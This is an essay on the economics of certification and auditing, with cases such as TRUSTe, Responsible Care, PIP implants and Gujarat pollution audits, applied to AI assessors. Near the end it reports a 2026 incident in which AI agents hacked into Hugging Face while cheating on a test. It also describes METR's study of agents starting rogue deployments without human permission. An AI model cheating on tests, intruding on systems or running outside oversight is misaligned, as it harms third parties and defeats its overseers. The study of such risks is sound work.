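A certificate also gives its holder something to lose. Suppose a certificate brings a company $1 million a year in extra profit and, if lost, can be regained after a year. The company could save $50,000 by quietly dropping a safeguard it promised. Keeping the safeguard pays only if dropping it carries at least a 5% chance of losing the certificate. An auditor with a reputation to protect makes much the same calculation.

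### Why pass marks tend to be low

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may prefer to reveal almost nothing, even if it never lies and buyers are never fooled.

Suppose products range evenly in value from $0 to $100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The certifier announces a fee and what it will publish. If it publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25, the same as for Strausz's monopoly certifier. Only sellers of products worth more than $50 pay that fee, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per product on the market.

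Now suppose the certifier publishes only the fact that it has examined a product. If every seller buys this certificate, certified products sell for the average, $50, and buyers assume that anything without one is worthless. Sellers will therefore pay up to $50 for it. The certifier earns four times as much by revealing nothing about quality, because sellers are paying to keep buyers from assuming their products are worthless.

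The certifier does gain from a minimum standard if some products do more harm than good. Let values run from −$20 to $100, and call the pass mark *m*. For pass marks up to 20, products that fail are worth nothing or less on average, so the certifier can take the whole price of those that pass. It then earns

(100 − *m*)/120 × (100 + *m*)/2 = (10,000 − *m*²)/240

per product, which is highest when *m* is 0, at about $42. A pass mark of 50 would bring in only $25. Fewer products would pass, and those that failed would still sell for $15, so a certificate would be worth less to its holder.

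The most profitable standard therefore excludes only what would leave buyers worse off. It does not reflect harm to anyone else, such as strangers a dangerous AI model might hurt.

Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know about a product. In his model of a single certifier, the maker of a $90 product keeps no more than the maker of a $10 one, so it would pay a rival certifier to reveal the difference. Strausz was more pessimistic about competition because certifiers can take bribes in his model but not in Lizzeri's.

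A monopoly certifier has to reveal a little more if sellers can choose how much to spend on quality, because sellers wouldn't spend money on quality that buyers could never see. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, found that the certifier would still give only a noisy signal of quality.

A certifier may issue vague certificates for reasons other than greed. *Coarse Grades* considers a certifier that wants only to inform the public but cannot force anyone to take part. In the earlier example, developers disclosed only if doing so raised their esteem by at least 10 points, so those below 20 stayed silent. Suppose the certifier gives everyone between 10 and 24 the same grade. Readers then rate those developers at 17 and silent ones at 5. The gain of 12 is enough for developers between 10 and 20 to take part, so readers learn more overall even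 though the grade is vaguer.

This may be why the voluntary Energy Star label in the United States shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. Underwriters Laboratories also generally keeps exact test results confidential. A government that made AI certification compulsory could require more detailed grades without losing participants.

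### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave a fresh email address to each web form it found and counted the junk mail each address received. The software also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware.

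Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without the seal. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can be untrustworthy in more ways.

A certificate should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Here 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. Economists call this adverse selection, where the sellers most eager for a certificate are those with something to hide.

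Untrustworthy sites could easily get and keep a TRUSTe certificate. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own statements and charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. In its terms, it told users not to rely on its certificates. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had required no changes in response. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. If about 2.5% of its members were untrustworthy throughout that time, and both revocations were of untrustworthy members, such a site had less than a 1% chance of losing its certificate in any year.

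Edelman argues that the seal kept its value because visitors learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. In past membership lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998 and 3.4% among the 1,554 members of January 2006. He had to judge past members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

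TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe also certified privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His figures are good evidence that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but weaker evidence that TRUSTe failed to apply its own standard.

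BBBOnLine, a stricter rival run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local branch, which did its own checks. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with the 7 expected at the rate for uncertified sites, though a gap that small could be chance. The checks were slow, few sites applied, and the bureau eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

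### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and the association required no outside checks. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

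The researchers used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Membership did not seem to help. In the simpler comparisons, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox followed individual companies over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so their study does not show that joining made companies worse. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier.

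The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore cite real progress it would probably have made anyway.

The obvious remedy was an outside auditor. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. However, accidents are so rare that a moderate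 improvement would be hard to detect.

The standard itself was probably part of the problem. Responsible Care's original codes specified procedures but let companies set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices, so even an honest auditor who confirmed that it complied would learn very little about its emissions.

### When certified organisations are safer

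Process standards sometimes work. OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, also prescribed procedures rather than results. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. Contrary to Edelman's finding, workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%.

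A Danish study supports the first finding but is evidence against the second. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The risk of a severe accident was 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before they got the certificate, and 15% lower three years afterwards. Perhaps safer workplaces were more likely to apply, or workplaces improved while preparing for the first audit.

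Some evidence also supports environmental certificates. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved compliance with government regulations.

The evidence on hospitals is larger but more mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies of whether hospitals that pass an outside review do better. Accredited hospitals tended to follow good procedures more closely and discharge patients sooner. Results on deaths and infections conflicted, and accreditation had no apparent connection with how many patients returned within 30 days. As with Responsible Care, the clearest gains were in the things that reviewers look at. Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial, and Hussein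 worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation board.

One likely reason for the contrast between workplaces and websites is that injuries cost employers money, whereas junk mail annoys only the people who receive it. Employers therefore have their own motive to prevent injuries, and those with well-run workplaces can earn the certificate more easily.

Certified organisations may have been better from the start, or certification may have made them better. The difference doesn't matter to a customer choosing a supplier, because the certified one is the safer choice either way, but it should matter a great deal to a government that makes the certificate compulsory. Once every organisation has to hold the certificate, it no longer identifies the careful ones, and the only remaining benefit is whatever improvement certification causes. If the Danish result is right, that improvement could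 be close to zero.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not cleared for use in people. The fraud came to light in 2010. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received the implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. PIP held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

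TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a private certifier that assesses medical devices under European rules. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that it certified PIP's quality-management system and the implants' design file. PIP's paperwork described an acceptable product, but PIP was making a different one. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV Rheinland's position that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, never to check the implants themselves.

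Courts disagreed about whether the certifier was to blame. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, which left hundreds of women owing back the damages they had received. In 2017 the European Court of Justice considered a German patient's claim. According to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), the court held that notified bodies need not inspect devices themselves and may rely on the manufacturer's data. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reads the judgment more narrowly, as explaining what such bodies must do but not deciding whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

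France's Supreme Court reopened the matter in October 2018. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that TÜV Rheinland responded by calling the fraud "undetectable". In February 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence disagreed, saying that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the case covered more than 13,000 women and that the court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000.

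Three months later, the Paris appeal court ruled for victims in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Cyprus Mail (2021). TÜV Rheinland stresses in its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) that the same court dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs. Both sides appealed again, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) records four further decisions in May 2023.

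TÜV Rheinland won throughout in Germany. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

This case gives little reason to hope that lawsuits will keep AI certifiers careful. Courts in two countries reached opposite verdicts on the same certificate and the same fraud, and the litigation was still going 13 years after the fraud was discovered. A certifier that had promised only to review an AI developer's procedures could use the same defence after an accident.

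The Aix judges' point about the gel is more encouraging. A certifier could have caught PIP without cutting open any implants, by comparing how much gel it bought with how many implants it made. An AI auditor could compare the computing power a developer has paid for with the training runs it has disclosed. A large gap would give the auditor a specific question to ask, though it would not prove that the developer was hiding a model, since companies also use computing power to serve customers and run small experiments.

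### Certificates for AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the main international certificate for AI, takes the same approach as ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that control how it develops or uses AI. Auditors examine whether the organisation has such a system and follows it. They don't have to establish that any particular model is safe, so a developer could complete every required step, hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

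The organisation seeking the certificate chooses and pays the certification body. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Those general rules already provide for suspending and withdrawing certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) states that the market is new and that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria. The new standard may therefore reduce honest mistakes, but the certifier still depends on its client's fees.

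AIUC-1, the standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to testing the product. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records with some independence. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare, describes 51 requirements across areas such as security, safety and reliability. Auditors review a company's controls once a year, and technical tests run at least every quarter. Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, says auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make it misbehave. Such tests can expose faults the vendor did not know about, which a review of procedures rarely does.

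The quarterly tests also give AIUC regular grounds for withdrawing a certificate. TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years, which suggests that AIUC's willingness to withdraw certificates matters more than the number of prompts in the tests.

The oversight of AIUC-1 has weak points. AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas a separate organisation accredits the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The vendor chooses its auditor, so auditors compete for its business. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit. A company with five agents could certify the safest one and advertise the result. If the company is already listed on the public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it could also display the mark there.

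Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. Many of the agents submitted for certification will presumably run on models from Anthropic or its competitors. That is a conflict of interest worth disclosing, though there is no evidence that it has affected a certificate.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether holders of either certificate have fewer accidents than other companies. For agents, researchers could copy Edelman's method by putting certified and uncertified agents through the same tests without telling the vendors, and counting how often each group leaks data or takes an action it shouldn't. These failures are common enough to measure, but there would be almost no catastrophes to count.

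### Credentials for AI auditors

Individual auditors can now earn a certificate too, such as Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) from ISACA, a professional association for information-technology auditors. The exam has 90 questions on three areas, and about a third of it covers AI governance and risk, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*. The candidate or an employer pays the exam fee, which the training company Global Knowledge lists as €520 before tax on its page *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

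ISACA requires candidates for its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential to hold an active auditing qualification already, and holders to complete 10 hours of AI training a year, according to its *How to get AAIA certified*. Holders who let either lapse no longer meet the conditions for the credential. In July 2025, ISACA widened the pool of candidates by accepting six more qualifications. But 10 hours a year is not much for a subject that changes this fast. Holders also never have to retake the exam, because they renew every three years through further training, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

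There appears to be no evidence yet on whether certificate holders find more faults than other auditors. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors with more training reported more violations, which gives some indirect support to the idea that certificate holders would too. But passing an exam does not change who pays the auditor.

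## Which reforms have made auditors more truthful?

Better-trained auditors may find more faults, but they still need a reason to report them. In Gujarat, the state's pollution regulator let economists redesign the audit market for half of the eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues measured how much more truthful the auditors became by comparing their readings with repeat readings taken by other experts. Researchers studying accounting reforms can rarely check auditors' reports this way, so their results are harder to interpret.

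### An audit market that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

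Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably inventing some readings. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following them up.

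### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. These back-checks typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges held a different class of audit licence, so they would never compete for these plants' business.

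In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, they calculated

Δ*ₚ* = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

They averaged this figure over six water pollutants and, separately, over three air pollutants. The auditor's overall score was the mean of the two averages:

Δ(all) = [Δ(water) + Δ(air)] / 2.

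A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. Suppose an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, below the legal limit of 150, but a back-check finds 210. If the standard deviation is 100, Δ for that pollutant is −0.7. If every other reading matches its back-check, the air average is −0.23 and the overall score is −0.12.

The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor with eight of these plants would lose 140,000 rupees a year, or about $2,800, by falling from the top group to the bottom one.

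The formula let errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor could hide an understated reading by overstating another. It also based pay on rank, so half of the auditors would have earned the top fee even if all of them had misreported.

### How much false reporting stopped

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster if plants had been cleaning up only as much as they had to, so the auditors must have made up many of their readings.

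Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the figure in back-checks was 56%. Duflo and colleagues count the difference, 29% of readings, as false compliance. Under the new system, auditors reported about 67% of readings as within the limit, and the back-check figure was about 62%. False compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

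Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The difference therefore can't be due to more honest firms being more willing to join the new system, or to differences in firms' total income.

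This comparison is less conclusive when it uses the back-checks, which were available for far fewer readings. Overall, the new system removed nearly 70% of the underreporting, a change of 0.21 standard deviations. Within the same audit firms, the change was 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Plants under the new system also became cleaner during the experiment, which should have lowered the readings an honest auditor would report. Comparing only what the audit firms reported therefore probably understates how much their behaviour changed.

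Around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit report in a typical year. When the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not report, the estimated fall in false compliance shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points.

### Cleaner factories, but only the worst ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution, the original reason for the audits, was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the effect on air sound more certain than it is.

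The size of the overall effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The likely reason is that moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. Likewise, an accurate AI audit would probably do little to change a developer's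 behaviour if nobody was likely to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and are far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers tested the reform as a single package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor may care more about being hired again than about being caught by a back-check. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor paid a generous flat fee can skip the work, or take a bribe as well.

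Higher pay probably did little by itself. Auditors under the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old average, but taking the readings properly cost about 26,000 more than not taking them. An auditor that switched from inventing readings to taking them would therefore typically have made slightly less profit. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

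The evidence for the accuracy bonus is better. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at plants under the old system. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump. But if the bonus did cause it, auditors were still underreporting a good deal at the end of the first year, despite random assignment, flat fees and back-checks.

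Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now thought they could be back-checked there too.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers could have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. Pollution is also easier to check than most findings about an AI model's safety, because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney a few days later.

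### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and on-site back-checks. The changes did not include a bonus for accuracy. Because the High Court had created the audit scheme, it also had to approve the changes, and it did not do so until 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy".

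Since early 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still examining the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions it considered practical and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave 3ie a specific reason for the delay, but it suspected a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

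Gujarat kept random assignment and the fixed fee, the parts of the package on whose individual effects the experiment provided the least evidence. These stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but they do not reveal whether the auditor took the readings.

The later evidence is not encouraging. In May 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies, published a review of air pollution control in Gujarat. Its chapter *Other important issues* examines audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. The reports' air pollution figures did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous chimney monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The reports were not public.

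These mismatches don't prove that auditors lied. Pollution varies from day to day, and the chapter does not report whether the auditors' figures were too low. The sample also included power stations and refineries, whereas most plants in the experiment were textile factories. But the board had never introduced routine back-checks, which would have shown whether the auditors were at fault.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but had changed nothing by 2019. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits, which require random assignment and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the plants they examine. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also refer to audits that a company assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's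 *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest created by how auditors are paid.

Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle. Mongabay India reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of Bihar's board, told the outlet that the authorities would still have to act on any violations auditors reported.

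### Inspecting the accountants

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in a 2002 law, decides who may audit listed American companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Its inspectors review an audit firm's past audits. These reviews are less conclusive than a Gujarat back-check because the inspectors do not independently measure the audited companies' finances.

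*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect all of these auditors, but some governments did not let it inspect those in their countries, so auditors serving the same American market did not all face inspection. Comparing American audits before and after 2002 would not isolate the effect of inspections, because the law that introduced them also changed much else.

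Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are. The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began. The effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

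This is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of inspection changes what auditors do. Its main weakness is that governments did not refuse inspections at random. If accounting in the countries that refused was changing differently for some other reason, that difference would look like an effect of inspection.

It is also uncertain how much of the change was greater truthfulness. Suppose uninspected auditors warn about 10 companies in 100 and inspected auditors warn about 15. The uninspected auditors may be suppressing five warnings, or the inspected auditors may be protecting themselves by warning about healthy companies. The fall in earnings management favours the first explanation, since needless warnings would not make clients' accounts more reliable. But researchers can only estimate earnings management from the accounts, whereas Duflo and colleagues could compare two readings from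 the same chimney.

Inspections also seem to make audits more credible. Shroff (2020), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, estimated that companies' financing and investment decisions responded when the PCAOB found no deficiencies in their auditor's work. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two other studies, by Aobdia and Shroff and by He and colleagues, in which inspections abroad raised investors' confidence in companies' accounts. Such confidence is valuable to companies, but it can be misplaced, as it was with the TRUSTe privacy seal. Lamoreaux's results are therefore more relevant to whether a similar overseer would make AI auditors honest.

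### Making companies change auditors

Mandatory rotation limits how many years an auditor can keep the same client. Suppose a client brings an auditor $100,000 in profit a year and would dismiss the auditor for honestly reporting bad results. If the relationship could last indefinitely, honesty would cost the auditor $900,000 in future profit, using the same discount factor of 0.9 as before. With a five-year limit, honesty would cost about $310,000 in the first year, $90,000 in the fourth and nothing in the fifth.

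A new auditor may also expose what its predecessor hid, but it has a reason to keep quiet because it wants the company's business.

The calculation also assumes that other companies don't care how the auditor treated its last client. In practice, an auditor that regularly loses clients to rotation has to keep winning new ones, and a reputation for leniency helps. Gujarat's old scheme already limited auditors to three years with a client, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit. The rotation rule might have reduced false reporting, but it did not prevent it.

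Short and colleagues found that auditors returning to a factory reported fewer violations. This supports rotating auditors only if the drop came from the auditors' familiarity with the factory and not from real improvement there.

Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works and may miss more in its first year. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation while Congress was considering the 2002 law, but it was left out. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's books take time to learn. The same would apply to a large AI developer, so a regulator could appoint its auditor for several years. The auditor would then get to know the company without depending on it for reappointment.

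### Limits on consulting

An auditor that also sells consulting to a client has two more reasons to be lenient. It may have to judge its own advice, and it may fear losing the consulting contract. If an auditor earns $100,000 in profit from a client's audit and $300,000 from consulting, a ban on consulting removes three quarters of the profit the client can threaten to take away, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client to keep the rest. A ban may also deprive the auditor of knowledge about the company that it would have gained through consulting.

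The 2002 law restricted the services that American auditors could sell to audit clients, and the Securities and Exchange Commission added rules on restricting and disclosing such work in 2003. Audits may have improved as a result, but the PCAOB was created at the same time, and companies and auditors had just seen Arthur Andersen collapse. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, so the effect of the limits is much less certain than the effect of inspections.

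Research on credit ratings indirectly supports keeping commercial work away from the people who decide an audit's outcome. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one rating agency. The team that monitored existing collateralized debt obligations judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and disagreements between the two teams predicted later downgrades. The teams may also have differed in skill or information, so commercial pressure may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

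Another American reform changed when the auditee pays. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront, much as Bolton and colleagues later proposed. But an issuer can still take its next deal to a more generous agency.

India's 2025 rules assign auditors at random and bar them from having other contracts with the company they examine or auditing their own earlier work. If regulators applied only the two bans to AI, an evaluator that had designed a developer's safeguards could not certify them, but an evaluator with no other business with the developer could still judge the developer leniently to win the next audit.

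## How do AI safety assessors work in late 2026, and what can they not say?

Several of the best-known AI assessors take no fee from the developers they examine, so they can't win repeat business by being lenient. But they still need developers to give them access again. A court order gave auditors in Gujarat access to factories, whereas an AI assessor usually sees an unreleased model or a training record only because the developer has agreed to show it, and the developer can attach conditions to what the assessor publishes.

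Those conditions became a public issue in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies responded by promising "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly followed. The terms the two companies agreed that autumn differ a good deal.

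### METR's pilot at four companies

The widest assessment so far came before those promises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures.

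METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

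Any company could also leave the pilot, without METR telling anyone, until it approved its own information for publication. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay. The four named companies all stayed, but a fifth could have joined and left without the public knowing.

A company's option to withdraw from an assessment can soften the report even if no company uses it. Suppose an assessor has ten criticisms of a company, and the company would withdraw rather than have more than seven published. An assessor that insists on all ten publishes none, so even an assessor that cares only about informing the public may drop three.

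METR acknowledged the pressure, though it did not describe a bargain of that kind. It stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions. It flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

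A careful assessor should leave out claims it can't defend, but if it does so only when they are unflattering, its report can be slanted even though every sentence is true. The lack of comparisons may matter more, because the safest of the four companies gets no credit for being safest when a report covers only the industry as a whole.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on October 15, 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI named four assessors a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's announcement and from that of Apollo Research, one of the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a third set of terms.

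| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | A wider range of internal information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access like an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |
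| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
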